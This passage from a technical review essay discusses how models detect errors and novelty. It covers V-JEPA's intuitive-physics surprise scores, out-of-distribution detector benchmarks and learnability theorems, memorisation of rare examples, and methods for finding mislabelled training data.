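The strongest evidence that a model can pick out errors after training on unlabelled, ordinary examples comes from video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a joint-embedding model from Meta. Its training videos showed everyday activities, and many were tutorials. None of the test clips were among them.

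During training, the software hides blocks of a video, and a predictor network estimates the features of the hidden parts. A second encoder, whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the main encoder's, supplies the correct features. The procedure doesn't refer to objects or physical laws.

For the test, the researchers borrowed a method from studies of infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. The model receives *C* frames of a clip and predicts the features of the next *M* frames. Its "surprise" is the distance between the prediction and the features of what actually follows:

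$$S_t = \big\lVert\, \text{predictor}\big(\text{encoder}(V_{t:t+C})\big) - \text{target encoder}(V_{t:t+C+M}) \,\big\rVert_1$$

The two clips in a pair differ in only one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both clips but never reappears in the impossible one. The model gets the pair right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels instead of features, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Its different training data may explain part of the gap, but the comparison suggests that the bias towards predictable features helps. A version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every property tested in IntPhys. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025)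 reports a similar effect in models that learn to predict the features of a fixed encoder, so the result doesn't depend on V-JEPA's particular defence against collapse.

In a more detailed comparison with untrained networks, Garrido and colleagues found clear gains for object permanence, the principle that objects don't appear or vanish, but no significant gain in GRASP for collisions or for solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other. For each property, they also chose the number of frames shown to the model that gave the best score. Choosing it this way requires labelled examples of impossible clips, although V-JEPA stayed above chance when they fixed the number in advance.

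### Matched pairs and single clips

A matched pair of clips makes the task easier, as a minimal pair of sentences does, because most of what makes the scene hard to predict is the same in both clips. A detector in ordinary use receives only one clip, without a possible version of the same scene to compare it with.

In Garrido and colleagues' results for object permanence in IntPhys, the average surprise was only about 0.008 higher for impossible clips than for possible ones, while the standard deviation was 0.012 among impossible clips and 0.016 among possible ones. If the scores follow bell curves, a random impossible clip would score higher than a random possible clip only about 65% of the time. Using the highest surprise in each clip instead of the average raises this to about 86%, because a single violation then counts for more than the general difficulty of the scene. With this score,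 V-JEPA matched or beat human volunteers on single clips from IntPhys.

IntPhys consists of simple scenes, though. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with realistic lighting, more varied scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene comes in four versions, so that the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball should bounce off a brick in its path but roll on if there is no brick.

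| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | not tested here | 96.4% |

The models judged pairs of clips, while the people judged clips one at a time. The models' scores are also the best from about a dozen settings each. When the models judged single clips, their scores were even closer to chance. Part of the drop may be due to poor memory, because these models process only a few seconds of video at once. More natural training footage didn't help either. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras on children's heads, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2.

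Progress since then has been modest on most measures. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which adds training on physical measurements over time, reached 57.8% on GRASP pairs, 2.2 points above a comparison model without them. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) measured how smoothly features change from frame to frame in encoders trained only on still images. Individual encoders scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on IntPhys 2, a majority vote among four scored 77.5%, and a rule that uses the most confident encoder's answer scored 93.3%. Because 93.3% is remarkably high for encoders that are each right about 60% of the time, the individual scores are a safer guide to how informative smoothness is.

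The encoders in GEOPHYS had no physics training, but Internò and colleagues used labelled pairs of possible and impossible clips from another benchmark to choose a layer and a measure of smoothness. They describe the result as a correlate of plausibility and don't claim that the encoders represent physics. Their measures barely distinguish a clip from the same clip played backwards, so a broken cup reassembling itself could look as smooth as the cup breaking.

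### What the surprise score responds to

High surprise can also come from the wrong part of a video, so higher surprise for the impossible video in a pair doesn't guarantee that the impossible event caused it. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation becomes visible and compared the surprise there with the surprise over the whole predicted part of the clip. For an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on children's head-camera video, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. The whole-clip measure was right on only 66 pairs, and on 19 of those, surprise at the violation itself was higher for the possible video. This early version was weak, and the two measures agreed much more often by the end of training.

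Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated physical validity from motion. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. For each setting, they made one version in which the ball stops at the height of the platform and another in which it keeps falling. Each motion is therefore normal in one setting and impossible in the other, because the ball should stop at the platform but fall through the opening.

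V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped than when it passed through, both over the opening and on the platform. Over the opening, this looks like a correct response to an impossible event. On the platform, however, it means the error was higher for a ball coming to rest normally than for one passing through solid material. The researchers then set a single threshold on separate clips and used it to classify new clips one at a time. This method was right 53.9% of the time, with possible and impossible clips weighted equally. It flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform.

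The experiment covers one type of simulated scene, so it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 has learned nothing about physics. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that probes can separate possible from impossible clips using features from about a third of the way through the model's layers. On scenes from IntPhys 2 that the probe hadn't seen, Hristov and colleagues got 57.9% this way, against about 50% with features from a pixel-predicting model. As with grammar, the features contain some information about validity that the model's own score doesn't reliably reflect, and the researchers needed labelled errors to find it.

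## How well do out-of-distribution detectors work?

Most out-of-distribution detectors for images start from an ordinary classifier, which has learned from labelled photographs to tell perhaps a thousand kinds of object apart. No photograph is labelled "none of these", so the detector has to recognise foreign images, meaning images outside all of the classifier's categories, without having seen any.

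### Four ways to score an input

A classifier turns an image *x* into a list of features, *e*(*x*), and then turns the features into one number per category, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits *z*₁, …, *z*_K into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A detector calculates a suspicion score for the image and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Four scores are especially common:

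$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_k p_k \qquad\qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{neighbour}} = \lVert e(x) - e_{(k)} \rVert$$

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability as a detector in 2016. The detector flags an image as suspicious if the classifier gives no category a high probability.

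The energy score, from 2020, also uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. It relies on the assumption that familiar images produce larger logits. Suppose a classifier with three categories gives one image the logits 10, 6 and 5, and another 5, 1 and 0. The top probability is 97.6% for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the energies are about −10 and −5, so by this score the second image is more likely to be novel.

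The Mahalanobis score has the same form as in SSD, except that μ is the average of a labelled category's features instead of the centre of a cluster. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the *k*-th closest training image, usually after scaling all feature vectors to length 1. It requires no assumption about the shape of the categories, but the detector has to store the training features.

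### What the success measures hide

Suppose 20 normal images have suspicion scores of 1 through 20, and four foreign images score 12.5, 16.5, 18.5 and 25. The AUROC is the share of normal-foreign pairs in which the foreign image scores higher. The four foreign images outscore 12, 16, 18 and 20 normal images respectively, which is 66 of the 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.825. For FPR@95, the threshold must accept 95% of the normal images, which means accepting every score up to 19. Three of the four foreign images also score below 19, so the FPR@95 is 75%.

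The same detector can therefore do reasonably well on one measure and poorly on the other. Papers also define FPR@95 differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts foreign images as the positives, so its FPR@95 is the share of normal images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the foreign ones.

Neither measure accounts for how rare foreign images are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are foreign, and a detector with an FPR@95 of 66.5% accepts 95% of normal images and 66.5% of foreign ones. It flags 495 normal images and about 34 foreign ones, so about 94% of its alarms are false.

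### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models against three collections of out-of-distribution images: pictures from other ImageNet categories, close-ups of textures, and photographs of plants and animals. Across all 42 combinations, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, ranging from 45% for the largest model on plants and animals to 83% for a small model on the other ImageNet categories. The energy score and two similar scores also averaged above 60%.

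A smaller experiment shows how detectors can fail. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks until it was right 95% of the time, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network never had to tell dogs from cats, so nothing in training rewarded it for learning the difference.

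Confidence can fail in the same way. When Li and colleagues trained another small network on cars and trucks, it gave dogs about the same range of confidence as trucks. Large ImageNet models were similarly confident about striped textures, and every score the researchers tried was close to chance at detecting them.

A detector can also make the opposite mistake and flag a normal image because it is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and a good classifier should spread its probability over the possible labels. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and tested how well the detector separated them from foreign ones. The AUROC was only about 0.6, because the detector treated uncertainty about which label to choose as uncertainty about whether any label applied.

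To find out whether a better score could extract more from the same features, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees labelled examples of both normal and foreign features, and tested it on fresh examples. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the harder collections from normal data. The researchers call its shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find a curved boundary that a linear one misses. But an ordinary detector has no foreign examples from which to learn either kind of boundary.

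They also found that keeping only the feature directions that best separated normal from foreign images raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign collection could make detection worse on another, so someone who doesn't know what foreign images will arrive can't tell which directions to keep.

Larger models help, but they don't make up for the lack of out-of-distribution examples. The largest model compared was a version of DINOv2, a vision model trained by self-supervision on a huge collection of images. On foreign ImageNet categories, its oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and the best ordinary detector fell well short of the oracle. Choosing the right directions would have closed much of the gap between that detector and the oracle.

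Li and colleagues report a similar failure with text, though it is less clear that the model was wrong. They used a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The threshold that accepted 95% of normal sentence pairs also accepted at least 95% of the pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so if the model answers those pairs correctly, it is right to accept them even though they come from a different distribution.

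### What the proposed repairs change

Ensembles and Bayesian methods compare the predictions of several plausible models. This should help with ambiguous images, because it splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y \mid x,\Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[H(p(y \mid x,\Theta))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

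*H* is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and Θ stands for the parameters of the different models. If two models both give cat and dog 50% each, the total is 1 bit, all from ambiguity. If one model gives cat 100% and the other gives dog 100%, the total is also 1 bit, but all from disagreement. A detector can flag disagreement and ignore ambiguity.

Li and colleagues object that models disagree less as they see more normal data, even though foreign images remain just as foreign. They trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and its ability to detect foreign images got worse as the training set grew, until it was close to that of a single model. This experiment kept the features fixed, which makes agreement easier to reach. Complete networks can agree on every normal image and still disagree elsewhere, so more data doesn't necessarily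 remove all useful disagreement. But they may also agree on a particular foreign image. For example, they will all label a dog as a cat if they have all learned that furry things with four legs are cats.

Another fix is to add an "other" category and train the classifier on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" category but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The category worked only for new kinds of images that were similar to the "other" examples used in training.

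Outlier exposure uses foreign examples differently. It keeps the original categories but trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{normal}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the model gives an outlier the same probability for every category, and α sets its weight. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and pictures from 597 other categories as outliers, training with this loss improved detection on most of the out-of-distribution datasets that Li and colleagues tested, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers.

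Training the classifier to be uncertain about a wide range of unfamiliar pictures also made it worse at handling valid changes, because some valid novelties fell within that range. Its accuracy fell by over 10% on covariate shifts, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures of the same categories from other collections.

In the OpenOOD results, the performance of outlier exposure also depended on the choice of outliers. For CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AUROC on similar foreign images from 0.80 to 0.88, the best result in the comparison, though Zhang and colleagues point out that one of the test collections closely resembled the outliers. On very different foreign images, its AUROC was 0.81, and several methods that used no outliers did better.

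Pretraining on more data is the most reliable of these fixes, but some of the gain comes from models having already seen the kinds of object that the test treats as unknown. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those with better accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at detection. Detection of other ImageNet categories improved sharply for models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that contains those categories.

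### Blurred dogs and unknown animals

To tell novel data from mistakes, a detector should flag foreign images but accept unusual valid ones, such as a blurred photo of a dog or a drawing of a dog. Standard benchmarks mostly don't test whether detectors do the second, because their normal test images come from the same source as the training images.

Full-spectrum benchmarks add valid images that look different from the training images. OpenOOD's version for ImageNet adds corrupted photographs, renderings in other styles such as drawings, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. All show known categories, so the detector should accept them while still rejecting images of unknown categories. Zhang and colleagues found that adding these images lowered the AUROC of most methods by more than 10 points.

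Newer methods show a similar drop. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) compared their detector with results from the OpenOOD leaderboard. "Near" foreign images come from the collections whose images are harder to detect, and "far" ones from the easier collections. ASH and SCALE adjust a classifier's features before calculating the energy score.

| AUROC on ImageNet | Near | Far | Average | Full-spectrum average |
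|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SCALE | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| COOkeD, largest version | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The last two columns use the same foreign images. The scores fall because the detector rates many valid images as just as suspicious as foreign ones. Later work hasn't removed the problem. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces a new way of adjusting features, but it only matches similar methods on the full-spectrum test, where ASH, from 2023, still does best.

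Part of the drop comes from how the benchmark counts mistakes. The standard ImageNet classifier in this comparison labels 76% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 54% once the altered images are included. If it would label a drawing of a dog as a teapot, a user may want the detector to flag the drawing, but the benchmark counts that flag as a mistake because dogs are a known category.

Researchers disagree about whether detectors should flag such images. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that they should, because covariate shift can make a network's output unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise tests how well detectors catch corrupted and restyled ImageNet pictures. Flagging a blurred dog therefore counts as correct in these tests but as an error in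 the full-spectrum one. Both aims are reasonable, but a high score for detecting shifts is little evidence of whether a detector accepts valid novelties.

Training the classifier on altered images helps detectors. Zhang and colleagues combined a detector called SHE with AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of altered copies of each picture. The AUROC on near foreign images in the full-spectrum test rose from 0.61 to 0.70. AugMix relies on the alterations leaving the correct label unchanged, so it gives the classifier examples of valid novelty that the original photographs don't contain.

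Error rates also vary widely between the out-of-distribution datasets that make up an average. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average false positive rate of 39% on OpenOOD's ImageNet test, the best in its comparison. The rate was 15% for iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, but 70% for SSB-hard, which contains 980 ImageNet categories outside the usual thousand. A rate of 70% is too high for most uses under either definition of FPR@95.

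Some of the gap between near and far comes from how the benchmark defines them. With a thousand varied categories, it is hard to say which out-of-distribution images are similar in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet collections into near and far by how badly existing detectors did on them. CombOOD appears to be an exception to the gap, with a leaderboard AUROC of 0.95 on near images and 0.90 on far ones. However, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues couldn't get it to run for their additional tests, and the leaderboard has no full-spectrum result for it.

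### Detectors that know more words

Vision-language models have changed the task by adding knowledge of categories outside the classifier's list. The best known, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Such models are trained by contrastive learning on hundreds of millions of captioned images, according to *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026). To classify a picture without further training, CLIP compares the picture's features with those of phrases like "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. A detector can then use the maximum softmax probability over these similarities as its score.

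Other methods give CLIP names for things that might be foreign. NegLabel takes these names, called negative words, from a large dictionary, choosing words unlike the names of the known categories. A picture that matches a negative word such as "accordion" better than any known category is probably foreign. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) refines the choice of negative words. With a large CLIP model and ImageNet's thousand categories as normal, it reports an average AUROC of 0.950 and an average FPR@95 of 21.6% on four foreign collections. On iNaturalist, the AUROC is 0.997.

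These results are far better than those of ordinary classifiers, but the four collections show plants and animals, scenes and textures, which are mostly easy to tell from ImageNet photographs. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested NegLabel with a CLIP model of the same size, its AUROC was 0.95 on foreign images very different from the known categories and 0.78 on similar ones. Every CLIP method they tested had a wide gap between the two on ImageNet. When they used some kinds of texture as the known categories and others as foreign, no existing CLIP method scored above 0.70. The negative words did not help there and often made detection worse.

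The number of known categories also affects detection. With a medium-sized CLIP model and the maximum softmax probability, the AUROC on near foreign images was 0.85 when ImageNet was cut down to 200 categories and 0.69 with all 1,000, using the same foreign collections. With more categories, a foreign image is more likely to resemble one of them.

CLIP is less affected by changes in appearance. On a full-spectrum test with one near collection, the AUROC of CLIP without further training fell 9 points, from 0.75 to 0.66. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also trained a new final layer for the same image encoder on ordinary ImageNet photographs. That version started slightly higher, at 0.77, but fell 17 points, to 0.60. The narrower training data seems to have made the detector treat more of the unfamiliar but valid images as out-of-distribution.

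A detector can also learn from the unlabelled images it receives while in use. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes a method that provisionally sorts the first batch of test images into normal and foreign, then keeps updating the direction in feature space that separates the two. With CLIP, it beat the best existing method by 2.5 AUROC points on clean images and by 12.1 points under severe corruption. The incoming images contain information about the foreign source that the training set lacks, much as the unlabelled samples did in Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis's theorem.

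In these results, CLIP is recognising familiar objects that are missing from a list of categories. A picture of an accordion doesn't belong to any category on a list without accordions, but CLIP has almost certainly seen many accordions and their name in training. Recognising such objects is very useful in practice, but the results don't show how CLIP would treat a kind of object absent from its training data.

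### When can detection be learned?

Theorists have asked whether any learner could solve the general problem. In the usual set-up, the learner sees only normal inputs. At test time, a share α of the inputs comes from the other source, and the learner's error is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,\Pr(\text{reject a normal input}) + \alpha\,\Pr(\text{accept a foreign input})$$

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call out-of-distribution detection learnable if a detector's error approaches that of the best available rule as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of sources under consideration, one of valid data and one of novel data. They prove that this is impossible in general when the two sources can overlap.

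A simple case shows why. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half the test inputs are foreign. The foreign inputs all fall within one of the ten stretches from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, but the learner doesn't know which. Someone who knew would reject only that stretch and be wrong on 5% of test inputs. The learner sees the same kind of sample in all ten cases. If it rejects a fraction *f* of the range, its error averaged over the ten cases is

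$$\frac{f}{2} + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

so it does no better than guessing, whatever it rejects and however many normal examples it has.

Detection can be difficult even when the valid and novel sources never produce the same input. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors based on standard fully connected neural networks, the problem is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition, but a small colour picture with 3,072 values, each with 256 settings, can take 256³⁰⁷² forms. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and look for narrower conditions under which detection can succeed.

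In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) separate two meanings of "learnable". In uniform learning, a single sample size must be enough for every pair of sources. In non-uniform learning, the learner may choose when to stop drawing examples and can draw more in harder cases. They prove that even non-uniform learning, the weaker kind, can be impossible when the sources never overlap.

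The proof uses rules that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one, like the single exception in Gold's game. This class of rules has a VC dimension of only 1, so it would be very easy to learn from labelled data. From normal examples alone, no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping sources, which is 25% if half the test inputs are foreign.

If every foreign input is guaranteed to be more than a known distance τ from every input the normal source can produce, a learner can accept everything within τ of a training example and never accept a foreign input. This guarantee matters because normal data alone can't be used to measure how many foreign inputs a detector accepts. The learner's only possible mistake is to reject normal inputs that are far from all its examples. It can estimate how often that happens by testing on fresh normal data, and keep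 drawing examples until the rejection rate is low enough.

This gives non-uniform learning. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that uniform learning also needs something else, such as a known limit on how widely the normal inputs spread. For example, let normal inputs lie somewhere between 0 and 100, with a gap of 1, and divide the range into 100 cells of width 1. One example makes its whole cell safe to accept. After *n* examples, the expected share of normal inputs in cells without an example is at most

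$$\frac{100}{2.718\,n}$$

which is 3.7% for 1,000 examples. Without a limit on the range, the normal inputs could be spread evenly over a million cells, and 1,000 examples would cover at most 0.1% of them. High dimensions cause the same trouble. Dividing each of a small picture's 3,072 values into just two ranges gives more than 10⁹²⁴ cells, so a detector for images needs features that bring related pictures close together.

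The theorems are compatible with good benchmark results because they require a detector to succeed against every foreign source of a given kind, while a benchmark uses only a few fixed collections. Textures and house numbers may well lie far from photographs of animals in a classifier's feature space, so something like the required gap exists. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this sort, and because the methods don't face the worst case. The gap shrinks or disappears when foreign images are similar to the valid ones, as it did for the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats.

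Benchmarks also give developers information that the learner in the theorems lacks. OpenOOD supplies out-of-distribution validation images for tuning a detector's settings. For ImageNet, these images come from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the far test sets. Zhang and colleagues keep the validation and test images separate, which is much better than the earlier practice of tuning on the test set, but a detector tuned this way has still not learned from normal examples alone.

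Even the positive theorems define "normal" as anything the training source could produce, so the ideal detector for the black-cat shelter still rejects a ginger cat. The assumption that errors lie some minimum distance from valid data is also a poor one. The false sum 48,271 + 1 = 48,273 differs from a true one by a single digit, so a learner that accepts everything close to a correct sum will accept many wrong ones.

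## Can a model tell a rare correct example from a mistake in its own training data?

The theorems assume that every training example is valid, but real collections contain mistakes, and a mistake that occurs once can look just like a correct item that occurs once. Suppose a corpus contains the sneezing sentence once, written as a joke, and "She disappeared the napkin" once, written by mistake. A model trained on this corpus gets one example of each, with nothing to mark the second as an error.

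The birdwatching club would have the same trouble if nobody had checked its file. Suppose that, besides the 60 species correctly reported once, the file contains 10 mistaken reports, each naming a different species that doesn't live in the area. If the club deletes every species with a single report, it loses 60 correct records along with the 10 mistakes. It can't use the number of reports to tell them apart, because all 70 species have exactly one.

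### Why an accurate learner memorises mistakes

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that a classifier that can't tell rare correct examples from mistakes should usually keep both. He treats a category such as "bird" as a mixture of subgroups, like particular species seen from particular angles. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a "long tail". He assumes that the learner can't reliably label examples from a rare subgroup until it has seen one.

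Many subgroups then appear exactly once in a training set of *n* examples. Some of these singletons come from subgroups with a probability near 1/*n*, and memorising such a label raises accuracy by roughly 1/*n*. Others come from far rarer subgroups that turned up by luck, and memorising their labels adds almost nothing to accuracy. A single example doesn't show which kind of subgroup it came from, so a learner can't memorise the useful singletons without memorising the others as well.

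The expected cost of getting a singleton's label wrong is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ for every singleton it fails to fit. In his example with *n* = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten equally common categories, the best possible error is about 15%. A learner that guesses at singletons is right a tenth of the time, so its error is higher by about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points.

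Whether a wrong label is worth memorising depends on the similar examples in the training data. If someone has labelled an ordinary cat "dog", thousands of correctly labelled cats contradict the label, and memorising it only does harm. But if the mislabelled picture is the only one of its subgroup, no similar example contradicts the label, and the learner does best to memorise it as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label. The smaller its lead over the next most likely label, the less the learner loses by not memorising it. Feldman adds that in most benchmark datasets the mislabelled examples are mainly atypical ones, which have few similar examples to correct them.

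The argument depends on the assumption that learning about one rare subgroup does not help with another. A model with good general features may recognise a new species as a bird without having seen an example of that species, so it would not need to memorise one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also notes that it is unclear how well some of the theoretical settings in this literature represent typical datasets, and that memorising can hurt when a large share of the labels are wrong.

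### Taking the memorised examples away

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They measured how far a network memorises example *i* by comparing networks that trained on it with networks that didn't:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid i \text{ included}] - \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

A score near 1 means the network gets the label right only if it has trained on that picture. Leaving out ImageNet's training pictures one at a time would take far too many training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the pictures, and compared the networks trained with a given picture to those trained without it.

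About 32% of the ImageNet pictures had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but if memorised pictures were mostly junk, we would expect removing them to lower accuracy less than removing random pictures.

In a second experiment, Feldman and Zhang looked for training pictures that made a large difference to how well a model classified particular test pictures. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, 888 test pictures depended heavily on at least one memorised training picture, and 774 of them on exactly one. When Feldman and Zhang removed these influential training pictures, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of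 the overall loss.

These experiments are good evidence that some singletons matter in the way the theory predicts. But part of the effect is an artefact, because CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and the strongest links were almost always between near-identical pictures or pictures from the same set of photographs. The experiments also don't show that memorising mistakes is useful in itself. Feldman and Zhang found that the high-scoring pictures included atypical examples, outliers and mislabelled pictures, and removing them all together measures only their average value.

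A trained network's features may not reveal which pictures it memorised. When the researchers kept the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the final layer on random subsets, the number of pictures with a score above 0.25 dropped from 18,099 to 38. Training the full network had already moved the features of memorised pictures close to those of others with the same label. A detector that looks for training pictures far from the rest of their category could therefore miss a mislabelled one.

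*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

### Looking for labels that other examples contradict

A mislabelled example in a common subgroup differs from a rare correct example because its neighbours have conflicting labels, and several methods exploit this difference. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, describes mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare subgroups as statistically indistinguishable during training, which is too strong for mistakes of this kind.

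Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) made the most direct attempt to tell the two apart, in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They split a training set in half and trained a network on the first half until it reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. Then they continued training it on the second half alone and recorded when it forgot each example from the first. If a cat in the first half is labelled "dog", the correctly labelled cats in the second half soon lead the network to classify it as "cat". The network forgets a rare correct example slowly because little in the second half resembles it.

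When 10% of CIFAR-10's labels were changed at random, forgetting time identified the changed labels with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for how late the network first learned each picture. The network's average confidence in each label during the first round did about as well, at 0.95, so the second round isn't essential for finding mistakes, but it is more useful for deciding which pictures to remove. Removing the pictures the network learned last lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, presumably because many of the late-learned pictures were rare and correct. When the data contained changed labels, removing the pictures the network forgot first improved accuracy.

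The tests favored the method, however, because the researchers simulated mistakes only in common subgroups. Their proof makes the same assumption. The network should forget a mislabelled picture from a rare subgroup as slowly as a correct one, because no similar pictures would contradict its label. The method can also mistake correct examples for errors. A network trained to tell horses from airplanes quickly forgot unusual but correctly labelled pictures of horses against blue backgrounds and airplanes against green ones.

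In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability a language model gave to each example's label, averaged over training. They reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a collection of fill-in-the-blank questions, and trained a simple detector to find them from this average. The detector was perfect on further reversed labels. On the original data, 67% of the examples it flagged in WinoGrande and 76% in another dataset, SNLI, were mislabelled or ambiguous.

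The detector flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 examples. The researchers also found problems in 4% of a small sample of the examples it didn't flag. If that rate held throughout, the detector would have missed about 19,000 bad or ambiguous examples, compared with the 11,000 it caught. Difficult examples were also useful for training. A model trained only on the hardest third of WinoGrande scored 87.2% on a separate test of the same skill, while a model trained on all of WinoGrande scored 86.0%.

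*Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method of the same name that scores each example with a model that hasn't trained on it. The method uses disagreements between the model and the given labels to estimate how often people mistake one category for another, and so how many labels are wrong. It then flags that number of examples, starting with those where the model scores another label furthest above the given one. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten standard test sets and showed each flagged item to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

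| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed | Share of flags confirmed | Errors in whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.8% |
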